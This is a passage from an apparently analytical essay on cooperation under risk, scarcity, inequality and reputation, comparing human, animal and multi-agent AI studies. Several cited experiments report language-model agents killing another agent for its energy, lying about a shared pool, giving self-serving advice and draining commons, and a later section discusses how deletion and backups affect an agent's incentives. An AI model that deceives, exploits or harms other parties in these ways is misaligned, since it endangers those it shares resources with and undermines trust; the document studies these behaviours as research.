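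Six copies of Qwen3-235B mostly paid 2 units a round until the last round, when almost all of them paid nothing. They reached the target in 2 per cent of games, although every group would have succeeded if each agent had repeated its previous move. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one Gemini agent, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 paid slightly more than they had to and could still reach the target after the same replacement. Five Qwen agents reached it in most games when grouped with one Grok 4.20 agent, which habitually overpaid. These failures came from the agents' choices rather than bad luck, so they don't give a value for ρ. They do show that a group of copies may have no member that compensates for a habit they all share.

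The experiment also tested whether shared risk made the models contribute. An agent that pays its share ends up with 20 units, while members of a group that pays nothing keep 40(1 − p) each on average, where p is the risk of losing everything, so paying is worthwhile only when p exceeds one half. In the original game with human players, groups reached the target in half their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent. Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and contributing could achieve nothing.

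When agents were told that only their own cash mattered, Claude's average contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4. Only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed clearly more at high risk than at low risk, giving 7.7 units at 10 per cent and 20.1 at 90 per cent. Great caution could explain contributing the full share at low risk, but not at zero risk. Most of these models seem to have contributed their full share by default, rather than in response to the risk.

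### Food sharing among foragers

If sharing is a form of insurance, people should share unpredictable foods more widely than reliable ones. The Ache of Paraguay and the Hiwi of Venezuela do share large game, which hunters often fail to get, more widely than small foods that anyone can easily collect. Families also tend to give more to those who give to them.

Neither pattern is conclusive. A large carcass is hard to guard as well as hard to get, so its owner may just be tolerating scroungers. Generous hunters may also gain a reputation that attracts mates or allies. *Risk and the Evolution of Human Exchange* points out that families who live close together could appear to exchange food when they are taking it from each other.

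That study tested the insurance explanation in a virtual world where people could forage in either of two patches and give food away, with nothing to enforce any agreement. People hardly shared in the patch with steady returns, but sharing rose sharply over time in the patch where returns were highly variable. This supports the insurance explanation, since people with no prior arrangement started to share when their returns varied. But the variable patch also yielded more food on average, so people there may have shared more partly because they had more to spare.

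### Osotua, the Maasai umbilical cord

The Maasai, who herd livestock in East Africa, form partnerships called osotua, their word for umbilical cord. Herders ask osotua partners for animals only when they are in need, and only for as many as they need. The partner gives the animals if this does not threaten the partner's own survival, and the gift creates no debt. The Maasai also lend livestock under another arrangement, esile, in which the borrower must repay with an animal at least as valuable as the one received.

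*Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) compared the two systems by simulating pairs of herders. Each herder started with 70 animals and needed 64 to support a family. Herds grew by 3.4 per cent a year on average, but drought or disease sometimes reduced them. Under both systems, herders asked for help when their herds fell below 64. Osotua partners gave whatever they could spare, while lenders refused anyone who had not repaid the last loan.

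Herds survived longest under osotua and for the shortest time without any exchange. Osotua had the clearest advantage over lending when a disaster took 20 to 30 per cent of a herd, or when disasters struck in 5 to 10 per cent of years. Whatever the exchange rule, every herd survived if disasters were mild enough and none did if they were severe enough.

| | No exchange | Lending | Osotua |
|---|---|---|---|
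| Correlation between partners' survival times | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Inequality between herds (Gini coefficient, where 0 is equal) | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The near-zero correlation without exchange means the simulated disasters struck each herd independently, which is the best case for pooling risk. A real drought hits neighbouring herds together, so the simulation probably overstates how much osotua helps during one, though it should be more accurate for theft.

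Osotua also requires a lot of generosity. Neither system reliably did better than no exchange unless partners gave at least 80 per cent of the time when asked and able. Because nobody keeps accounts in osotua, animals may go in one direction for years. Aktipis notes that cheating means asking without need or refusing despite having plenty, so others can detect it by looking at the two herds, without a record of past gifts. People who rely on being rescued may take less care of their animals, and the Maasai counter this by expecting osotua partners to be restrained and responsible.

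A developer could reproduce most of this. Agents would need stocks that carry over from round to round, a level below which they drop out, and the ability to give to each other. Disasters would have to strike different agents at different, unpredictable times. Aktipis and colleagues expect that keeping accounts would work well enough if the timing were predictable. Agents would also need to see each other's stocks, because otherwise an agent could gain more by pretending to be poor. In many training set-ups, every agent starts each task with a fresh budget and so has no need for insurance.

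### When everyone is short at once

Pooling fails when everyone needs help at the same time. The COVID-19 pandemic came close to this, and it also made contact with others dangerous. *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Guevara Beltran, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) surveyed an international sample of 1,006 people at 14 points between March and August 2020. Over those months, people tended to feel a stronger sense of shared fate with others but became less inclined to cooperate. They were also less inclined to cooperate when there were more infections locally.

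People who felt a strong shared fate were the exception. Their willingness to cooperate held steady or rose. This fits the idea that people keep helping when they have a stake in each other's welfare, but generous people may also be more likely to feel connected to others. The survey also recorded what people said they would do, not what they did. In a US study that measured generosity with an economic game, people gave more when the local threat from the virus was greater.

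Other crises have brought bursts of cooperation that soon faded. Guevara Beltran and colleagues cite evidence that volunteering in the United States doubled for two weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, then returned to normal. People who have experienced war still cooperate more up to 12 years later, but only with members of their own group.

Scarcity can also turn people against each other, as with the herders in persistent poverty who were more willing to destroy a partner's earnings. Whether it leads to cooperation or conflict depends largely on whether some people have a surplus while others are short, and whether cooperating can produce or save enough for everyone. Osotua works because one herd is usually healthy when the other is failing. Scavenging a large carcass rewards cooperation in hard times because nobody can do it alone. When everyone is short and there is a fixed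 amount left, whatever one person eats leaves less for the others, which makes their stake in each other negative.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents in a simulated world where they used up energy at every step and died when it ran out. When food was plentiful, the agents often shared. In the test of extreme scarcity, two agents had 20 units of energy each and there was no food, so sharing could only change who died first. GPT-4o killed the other agent for its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83.3 per cent.

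Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, since both models faced the same scarcity. Calling the situation a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7 per cent. These are older models, and the figures appear to come from only six trials each. *The Energy Society* (2026) found subtler conflict in a world where every word an agent generated used up part of a limited budget, and agents stopped operating when their budget ran out. In the competitive version, agents sometimes gave each other self-serving advice.

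### Environments that respond to behaviour

Conditions may change regardless of what anyone does. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier describe the hypothesis that an unstable climate in East Africa favoured humans who could adapt. Selection can favour fixed behaviour when conditions stay constant, but it favours learning when they change between generations and only slowly within a lifetime. An unstable climate may therefore explain why humans are flexible, but it favours cooperation only if it also makes people more useful to each other.

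People's behaviour can also change their environment, as defectors did in the common-pot game. Geng and colleagues also studied a donation game with two states. A cooperator always gives up c, but the partner gains b_A when the environment is good and a smaller amount, b_B, when it is degraded. The environment is good in the next round if both players cooperate and degraded if either defects.

Take b_A = 3, b_B = 1.5 and c = 1. A player who defects in the good state saves 1 point. Both then cooperate in the next round, but each receives 1.5 points instead of 3. With a discount factor of γ, that loss is worth 1.5γ now, so cooperating is better when γ is above 0.67. The calculation is the same in the degraded state, where defecting saves 1 point and delays recovery by a round. In general, cooperating in both states is stable for reinforcement learners when

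γ > c/(b_A − b_B).

Unconditional cooperation is not stable in an ordinary repeated donation game, but it can be stable here because defection damages the environment, which lowers the defector's later payoffs even if nobody knows who defected. The damage must be large enough, however. If the degraded benefit were 2.5 instead of 1.5, a player could lose at most half a point in the next round, and no discount factor below 1 would make unconditional cooperation stable.

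Learners can also follow a rule of cooperating only while the environment is good. This rule is stable when the discount factor is above one third, but it is as fragile as grim trigger, because after one accidental defection both players keep defecting in the degraded state. In the simulations, learners that defected at first consistently ended up cooperating in both states.

Recovery takes one round in this model, while a fishery may need years. Slower recovery gives learners more reason to protect a resource but less reason to start restoring it. If recovery took two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation, players would lose 1.5 points in each of two rounds after damaging a good environment. But a player starting to repair a degraded one would have to wait two rounds for the reward, which would raise the required discount factor to about 0.82.

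### Language models sharing a resource

Nisioti and Moulin-Frier cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning agents learned by trial and error to share a common resource fairly. Recent tests have mostly used language models that were already trained.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, GovSim. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses. The agents can take 10 tons each every month, which adds up to 120 tons each over a year, but if they empty the lake in the first month, they get only 20 each.

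GPT-4o did best across fishing and two similar scenarios, keeping the resource going for all twelve months in 53.3 per cent of runs. Claude 3 Opus managed 46.7 per cent, and most of the other models never succeeded. Communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last longer. But when a greedy newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent.

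In GovSim, the lake could always support everyone. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) varied how fast a shared energy reserve renewed itself. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 drew on it for 24 rounds. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its own electricity supply going and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity. The agents could not talk, but they could avoid draining the reserve by cutting some of their demand or contributing surplus energy.

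All three models fully or almost fully preserved the reserve as long as demand did not exceed the reserve's maximum renewal rate. When demand was 10 per cent above that rate, the reserve averaged 13 to 36 per cent below the level at which it renews fastest. At 20 per cent above, the shortfall was 39 to 58 per cent.

Selfishness alone does not explain this. The researchers calculated that self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.95 would have preserved the reserve even in the harshest condition. With a discount factor of 0.90, such users would have drained it about as badly as the models did. The models had no discount factor in this experiment, but they behaved like users who undervalued their own future supply.

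*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in a version of GovSim where agents could starve. Each of the five agents needed 7 fish per round and dropped out for good if its catch and savings fell short. In some runs, agents could also write laws as short programs and vote on them. The laws could limit catches, move fish between agents or expel a member. The table shows how many runs lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving, which could include runs where agents expelled members.

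| Fish the lake could sustainably supply per round (the group needed 35) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falling to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falling to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The laws may have helped when fish were plentiful, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.21). Once the supply fell, the laws had almost no effect. In the middle condition, the lake could have fed everyone if the agents had saved enough in the early rounds, yet 95 per cent of runs failed.

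Scarcity made agents more willing to sacrifice themselves. In a separate test of a law that would remove one named agent, agents voted for their own removal 4 per cent of the time when fish were plentiful and 34 per cent when there were too few for everyone. But in the simulation itself, they almost always voted down laws that named someone to expel.

Two changes each raised the success rate in the harshest condition from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. The first let the models reason at greater length, and all eleven successful groups survived by expelling members. The second gave the group a starting treasury of 100 fish, which agents could use only by passing a law to distribute it. Ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury kept all five members. At its lowest, the lake supplied 7 fish fewer per round than the group needed, so the treasury could cover the shortfall for about fourteen rounds,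 longer than the game lasted. Sharing among the agents could not have covered it, because they all ran short together, whereas stored food carried a surplus from good times into bad ones.

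## Equality of power and vulnerability

Stored food carries a group through a bad season only if nobody stronger takes it. Among people of roughly equal power, nobody can simply take what the others have. Foragers were also vulnerable, meaning that anyone could go hungry or get hurt. Equality limits what people can do to each other, while vulnerability determines what they stand to lose, and either can exist without the other. A newborn baby is vulnerable but has less power than anyone around it, and two machines that nothing can damage may be exactly equal in power.

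### Why unequal strength weakens cooperation

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures that lived among humans but were so weak, in body and mind, that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. Hume thought that common humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice. By justice he meant rules such as respect for property, which people keep because they all do better when everyone keeps them. Someone who can take anything without fear of reprisal gains nothing from such rules.

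This is hard to accept as an account of what is right, because it seems to leave infants and severely disabled people with no claim to justice. It is more plausible as a prediction of what self-interested parties will do. Hume himself wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted the Europeans to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. Native Americans could resist and resent this treatment, so a large gap in strength seems to be enough for the stronger side to abandon justice, even if the weaker side is not helpless.

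Being stronger can also leave a hunter worse off. In the stag hunt, the stag is worth 6 in all and a hare is worth 1. If one hunter can seize the whole stag, the other expects to get nothing and hunts hares instead. The stronger hunter then has to hunt hares too, for 1. Both would do much better if the stronger hunter kept 4 and left the partner 2, but the partner has to believe that the stronger hunter will do it. Being free to leave protects the weaker hunter from ending up with nothing, but not from getting an unequal share.

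### Foragers who unite against bullies

Among chimpanzees, dominant animals usually get their way. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that human foragers reversed this. In what he called a reverse dominance hierarchy, the rest of the group unites against anyone who gives orders or takes too much. People start with criticism and mockery. If that fails, they may ignore the offender, drive him out or, in rare cases, kill him. On this account, people still like to dominate, but they would rather be equals than risk being dominated. Tomasello and colleagues suggest that such coalitions could have started at carcasses, since driving off a greedy companion is much like driving off another carnivore. Chimpanzees already form small coalitions in fights within their group.

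One objection is that the evidence comes from recent foragers. If Singh and Glowacki are right, some Pleistocene people lived in large, unequal settlements where such coalitions had failed or never formed. The equality Boehm describes also held mainly among adult men, who could still dominate their wives and children. Boehm also suggests that bullies left fewer descendants, so people evolved more self-control. That depends on how often groups punished bullies severely in the distant past, which nobody knows.

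Foragers may also have stayed equal without much organised resistance. The anthropologist James Woodburn pointed out that Hadza adults can find their own food, move camp when they like and use weapons that could kill anyone. Nobody controls what another person needs, and there is little stored wealth to seize.

A developer would have to build a different environment for each of these explanations. If Boehm is right, agents must be able to discuss an offender and act against it together. If mobility was the main cause of equality, agents need somewhere else to go and a way to earn reward there.

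### The rope-pulling experiments

Chimpanzees and children differ sharply in how they handle food that one partner could monopolise. In the rope-pulling test in *Engineering cooperation in chimpanzees* (Melis, Hare and Tomasello, 2006), pairs of chimpanzees stopped cooperating once the dominant animal took all the food from a single pile. The dominant animal then missed out on later meals. Pairs that tolerated each other around food were much more likely to work together and share.

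Dominance disrupts cooperation less when chimpanzees hunt monkeys. Tomasello and colleagues explain that dominant animals do not normally take small pieces of food out of a subordinate's hands, and that no animal can guard a whole carcass against a hungry crowd. Whether power undermines cooperation therefore depends partly on whether the reward is easy to seize.

Warneken, Lohse and colleagues (2011), in *Young Children Share the Spoils After Collaboration*, gave 32 pairs of three-year-olds a similar apparatus with four gummy bears or stickers. The children succeeded as often when all four rewards were in one pile as when two were on each side. They split the rewards equally in 70 per cent of successful trials overall. With one pile, they did so significantly more often than the 37.5 per cent expected if each reward had gone to either child at random. Usually one child took two and left two,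 and a child protested verbally in only 8 per cent of trials.

Teachers had rated one child as dominant in 18 of the 32 pairs, but this made no difference to success or sharing. In a second experiment with 24 new pairs, eight of which combined children from different preschool groups, neither dominance nor familiarity mattered.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the chimpanzees, who had no equivalent of the adults waiting outside the children's room. A child who grabbed everything might have expected those adults to hear about it. The children may have shared because they disliked taking everything, or because adults had already taken away much of the advantage of being stronger.

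### How much inequality reciprocity can bear

Reciprocity depends on each partner having enough to withhold. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much inequality reciprocity can withstand. In its two-player game, each player receives an endowment every round and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The pot multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity, r, and gives each player half the total. If r is 1.6, a player who contributes 1 point gets 0.8 back and so loses 0.2, while the partner gains 0.8.

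As before, w is the chance of another round. Let the players' endowments be e₁ and e₂. Hauser and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be stable only if

w × r₂e₂/2 ≥ (1 − r₁/2)e₁,

and the same holds with the players swapped. On the right is what player 1 saves by contributing nothing this round. On the left is the value of player 2's next contribution, weighted by the chance that there will be a next round. When both productivities are 1.6, the richer player can have at most 4w times as much as the poorer one. Beyond that, the poorer player has too little to withhold.

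The team compared five arrangements in an online experiment. According to the formula, the chance of another round needed to make full cooperation stable is different for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Productivities | Endowments | Lowest workable w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 1.6 and 1.6 | 1 : 1 | 0.25 |
| Unequal endowments | 1.6 and 1.6 | 3 : 1 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivities | 1.9 and 1.3 | 1 : 1 | 0.37 |
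| More productive player is richer | 1.9 and 1.3 | 3 : 1 | 0.23 |
| Less productive player is richer | 1.9 and 1.3 | 1 : 3 | None |

Unequal endowments can thus make cooperation easier when they match differences in productivity. In the last arrangement, cooperation can't be sustained however likely another round is, because if both players contribute everything, the richer one ends up with 2.9 points per round, less than the 3 it started with.

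Hauser and colleagues tested how differences in wealth and productivity affect cooperation in 203 pairs of people, who played for at least 20 rounds. Cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive player was richer. Pairs gained most when the more productive player was richer. In those pairs, most of the richer players contributed the same fraction of their endowment as their partners did.

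But inequality does not generally help. According to the theory, cooperation cannot occur when one player holds nearly everything. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, also found that inequality lowered the group's total payoff when contributions produced a return only above a threshold. Developers therefore have more reason to keep agents equal when training them on tasks with a threshold, such as a hunt that fails unless enough hunters join.

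### Keeping a training population equal

Agents that start out identical may not stay equal. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents with the same algorithm and payoffs. The agents were paired at random to play Chicken, also called Hawk-Dove. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 5 and the dove loses 2. Two hawks lose 10 each, and two doves score 0. Each agent could observe only its opponent's identity.

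In nearly every pair, one agent came to play hawk and the other dove, and most groups settled into a stable ranking. The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies, so an agent's rank seems to have been due to luck. Hierarchies depended on agents being able to recognise each other, which reputation also requires.

A settled hierarchy prevents fights. If neither agent knows who should yield, then at equilibrium each plays hawk five times out of thirteen and earns −0.77 on average. The payoffs of a dominant and a subordinate average 1.5, but the subordinate loses 2 every time. The environment left subordinates no good way to resist. They could not take turns because they could not see what had happened before, and they could not unite because they met only one opponent at a time.

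Information can also create inequality between copies of the same model. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a language model shared a pool of 120 dollars for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they left doubled each round, up to the original 120. In the unequal versions, one agent moved last and saw what the others had taken. This agent was either a "boss", with the same limit on taking as everyone else, or a "king", which could take everything left. In a final version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table shows how often the pool lasted all twelve rounds, over five runs each, for six of the eleven models.

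| Model | All equal | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For four of these models, moving last with more information was enough to make the pool collapse more often. Kings who emptied the pool also reduced their own earnings. Under the payoff rule, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. If the other three each take a sustainable 15, a king who also takes 15 earns 20 points per round, or 240 over the game. A king who takes the remaining 75 in the first round earns only 25 in total, because the pool is then empty. GPT-4o mini's kings took an average of 96 per cent of what was left. In the runs Borah shows where the pool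 survived, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round and then took a large share. Several models did the same in repeated games with a known ending.

Differences in ability also affect who gains from bargaining. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that, within one family of models, the more capable model got more of the gains whether it was buying or selling, but capability did not predict the winner between different companies' models. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently earned more than weaker opponents.

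The weaker party may not notice its disadvantage. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees at a median price of $12. For the same item, the stronger model, Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more as a seller than the weaker Haiku 4.5 and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. This is a problem for any attempt to copy Boehm's coalitions, because people don't unite against an advantage they haven't noticed.

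Equally capable agents may still be unequally vulnerable to exploitation if only some of them expect others to keep their word. In a game where diners split a restaurant bill, *When Agents Lie* (2026) found that a single Llama agent among Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. The Llama agent seemed to treat the others' announcements as commitments. A Claude agent among GPT agents earned exactly as much as they did.

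Trying to correct inequality by penalising agents for unequal rewards can backfire. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents to collect apples that grow back only if enough remain nearby. Half of the agents earned 0.5 points per apple and the other half 1.5, so agents that behaved identically earned different amounts. When agents were penalised for earning more or less than others, the low earners stopped moving. When agents were instead rewarded for staying close to equal earnings, the low earners used a beam to knock high earners out of the game, because this narrowed the gap.

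Demir and colleagues reduced these problems by judging each agent against the range of rewards it had received so far. Their revised methods also changed how strongly the penalties applied to different agents and how agents learned about each other's rewards, so this scaling may not explain all of the improvement. The scaling also allows unequal outcomes, since an agent whose rewards have always been low counts as well off when it does well by that standard.

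Removing the sources of power is safer than penalising its results. A developer can match agents by ability, have them choose at the same time, give them the same information and rotate any special roles. Limits on accumulated wealth would also help, though strict limits would remove the surpluses that agents need to insure each other. Agents should also be able to leave a bully or act together against one.

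Hume's problem remains even in a perfectly equal population. Agents that cooperate only because their partners can retaliate have no reason to spare a partner who can't. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, the extortioners became cooperative when they faced each other but exploited a frozen agent that could not learn to resist. Treating the weak well requires another motive, which Hume called humanity.

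### Agents that must keep themselves going

Some researchers have tried to build such a motive out of vulnerability. They start from homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as temperature or blood sugar within limits. A homeostatic agent has an internal variable, such as energy, and a set point where that variable should be. Its drive, D, grows as the variable moves away from the set point. The agent earns reward by reducing its drive:

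reward = β(D before − D after),

where β is a constant.

Suppose the set point is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, β is 100 and a meal adds 0.1 to energy. An agent at −0.1 earns 1 point by eating, while one at −0.5 earns 9. An agent at the set point would lose 1 point, because eating would push its energy too high. Unlike most reinforcement learners, which can always use more reward, a homeostatic agent can have enough, so it loses little by giving away its surplus.

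Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, asked when such agents would share food. They took the idea from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. They defined a vulnerable agent as one whose ability to look after itself declines as its condition worsens.

In the simplest environment, only one of two agents has food, and at each step it can eat or pass food to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with a 10 per cent chance per step, and the episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. The team compared agents that knew nothing about the partner's energy, agents that could see it, and agents with homeostatic coupling, whose total drive was

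D = D(own) + λ × D(partner).

Here λ is the strength of the coupling, which was 0.5.

Uncoupled agents rarely shared food, even when they could see that their partner was starving. Coupled agents kept themselves and their partners alive. They passed food when the partner needed it if they could see its energy level, and otherwise passed food often, regardless of need. The results were similar when the agent had to carry food along a corridor and when two agents moved freely in an open field.

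Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, added a more realistic version in which agents could not see each other's energy directly. Each agent had an outward expression that depended on its energy. An agent learned to read its own expression, then used what it had learned to read its partner's. In the corridor, coupled agents that had learned this kept themselves and their partners alive for 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 350 for agents that could read the partner's expression but were not coupled. The method works because both agents express their energy in exactly the same way and cannot fake it. An AI system that used itself as a guide to people could not rely on this, because people express their states differently from the system and can fake them.

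### How strong the coupling has to be

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a hand-built planner that does not learn, so its decisions are easy to trace. One agent has a single piece of food and an energy of 0.55, and its passive partner has an energy of 0.20. The planner evaluates only the agent's own predicted internal state, which includes the partner's distress multiplied by λ.

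The planner switches from eating to sharing when λ reaches about 0.91. The agents end up with 0.79 and 0.19 without coupling, and with 0.54 and 0.44 when λ is 0.95. The food is worth about 0.25 to whichever agent gets it, so we would expect a threshold near 1 under Roberts's rule.

The threshold would be lower if the partner needed the food more. In the example with squared drives, an agent at −0.1 gives up 1 point of reward by passing food to a partner at −0.5, whose drive falls by the equivalent of 9 points. Sharing then gives the agent a net gain in reward if λ exceeds one ninth.

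In a longer task, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to its partner at the other end. Coupled agents delivered it at step 9 of 18, which left the partner with 0.27 units of energy instead of 0.02. When Sanyal switched off the coupling or gave the agent false information about the partner, the agent stopped helping.

Coupling led the agents to help only when they used little energy. At low energy use, they helped at every tested λ from 0.25 to 1, but at medium or high energy use they did not help at any tested value. Sanyal changed the energy that food provided at the same time as the energy agents used to live and move, so we cannot tell which change prevented the agents from helping.

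### What vulnerability adds

The coupling experiments show less about vulnerability than they may seem to. By setting λ to 0.5, the developer gives the agent a stake of one half in its partner, and the agent acts on that stake. Sanyal notes that the planner has no separate goal of helping the partner, because the partner's distress affects the agent's own internal state. But a planner that tries to improve that state will choose the same actions as one with a suitably weighted goal of helping.

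The finding that seeing a partner's need is not enough also results partly from how the experiments were designed. In Sanyal's planner, information about the partner can affect decisions only through the coupling, as Sanyal acknowledges. Yoshida and Man's agents could in principle have learned to help without the coupling, but their rewards gave them little incentive to. Over a whole episode, rewards for reducing drive add up to roughly the difference between the first and last drive, so a well-fed agent earns nothing extra by staying alive and loses almost nothing when its partner starves and the episode ends. A reward for each step survived would have given it an incentive to keep the partner alive.

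In the open field, either agent could have an accident and need the other to bring food, so helping might have benefited the helper through reciprocity. But an agent's chance of an accident was only 1 in 2,000 per step. Yoshida and Man used a discount factor of 0.99, so the expected number of future accidents, discounted to the present, was just 0.05. The agents needed each other too rarely for this to be a good test of mutual vulnerability.

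A coupled agent that needed nothing for itself would pass on all its food, because it would have no other use for it. So the helper's own vulnerability does not produce its concern for others, and may compete with it. Vulnerability does give an agent a reason to care how others behave. Partners can rescue a vulnerable agent, which makes them worth keeping, and they can hurt it, which makes them risky to exploit.

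Neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal compared vulnerable agents with invulnerable ones. To isolate the effect of vulnerability, a developer could set λ to zero and let agents hurt and rescue each other often, then vary only whether the damage lasts. Agents trained this way may learn to protect their own energy by harming others. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, GPT-4o usually killed the other agent to take its energy when there was no food.

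### What a system with backups can lose

Deleting a running AI system does not destroy its skills as long as a usable copy exists. The system can still lose any work and memories added since the last backup, as well as the time before someone restarts it. Restoring it does not bring back money it has spent, access an operator has withdrawn or a partner who has found someone else. An operator can still end the system by deleting every copy, or by retiring it and leaving the backups unused.

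In training, a loss affects what an agent learns only if it lowers the agent's reward. Suppose an agent earns 2 points per round, has a discount factor of 0.9, and can steal 5 points from its partner. The partner can respond by disabling the agent from the next round on. The agent then loses 18 points at present value if the damage is permanent, but only about 3.4 if a backup takes over after two missed rounds. If the partner retaliates, stealing therefore increases the agent's discounted reward only when there is a backup.

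For permanent loss to affect an agent's training, the developer has to continue the episode without the disabled agent and give that agent no reward for the remaining rounds. When an agent's episode is cut short, some training code estimates what the agent would have earned afterward and credits it with that amount. Doing this for a disabled agent would cancel the loss.

Training can make an agent act as if it could die, even though an operator could restore it in deployment. Losing resources, access or a partner's trust can leave an agent worse off in both training and deployment, so these losses may be a better basis for training than simulated death.

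## Identity, memory and reputation

Losing a partner's trust harms an agent more when other partners hear about it. This is the basis of indirect reciprocity, in which people cooperate because third parties learn how they behaved. It can work even among people who never meet the same partner twice.

Suppose Ada refuses to help Ben, and Carl later has to decide whether to help Ada. Her refusal harms her only if Carl learns of it and acts on it. Someone has to see the refusal or hear about it from Ben. Whoever learns of it has to judge it by some norm and remember the judgement under Ada's name. Carl then has to look up that name and either refuse to help her or choose another partner.

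Cooperation can fail at each of these steps. If nobody learns of the refusal, Ada has the same incentives as in a one-shot game. If people judge by different norms, some will call her selfish and others prudent, so Carl learns little from her reputation. If she can change her name, he can't connect her to the refusal. And if Carl helps everybody regardless, Ada loses nothing by refusing.

### Image scoring and the leading eight

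Suppose everyone helps unless they know that a partner has a bad reputation, and they know a partner's reputation with probability q. In the donation game, a player who always helps earns b − c per round. Once word has spread, a player who never helps receives b only from partners who have not heard, which comes to (1 − q)b on average. Helping pays more when

q > c/b.

Geng and colleagues derived the corresponding condition for reinforcement learners. Refusing once saves c now. In the next round, the partner knows about the refusal with probability q and withholds b, and the learner discounts this loss by γ. Helping is therefore better when

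γq > c/b.

With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, q must exceed 0.37. Gossip could easily achieve that in a forager camp of 28 adults, but in a marketplace with a million AI agents, somebody has to keep records to reach it.

This condition assumes a norm called image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced in 1998. Helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one, whoever the recipient is, so someone who refuses to help a known cheat also gets a bad reputation. In Geng and colleagues' simulation, agents always refused bad recipients and learned only whether to help good ones. If they had been free to help bad recipients too, they would have found that doing so reduced their immediate payoff by the same amount and improved their reputation just as much. So whenever helping good recipients is worthwhile, helping bad ones is too, and learners stop punishing anyone. Tit-for-tat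 failed among reinforcement learners for the same reason.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later identified eight norms, the "leading eight", that avoid this problem by treating some refusals as justified. The table shows how observers judge a donor with a good reputation.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Leading eight |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad |
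| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Depends on the norm |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good |

Under all eight norms, a donor with a bad reputation can regain a good one by helping a recipient in good standing. Geng and colleagues find that when agents almost always know each other's reputations, learners can sustain cooperation under any of the eight norms if γ exceeds c/b. In simulations, agents that began by always defecting could learn each of the eight strategies.

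To apply these norms, observers have to know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did. If two observers disagree about the recipient, they will also disagree about whether a refusal was justified. However, *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to support cooperation among language models, cites a 2001 experiment suggesting that people judge a partner mostly by what the partner did, regardless of who the recipient was.

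### What happens when a new name is free

Online, someone with a bad reputation can return under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented a story to win sympathy in an online group for people with eating disorders. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang) calls this way of escaping a bad reputation "whitewashing".

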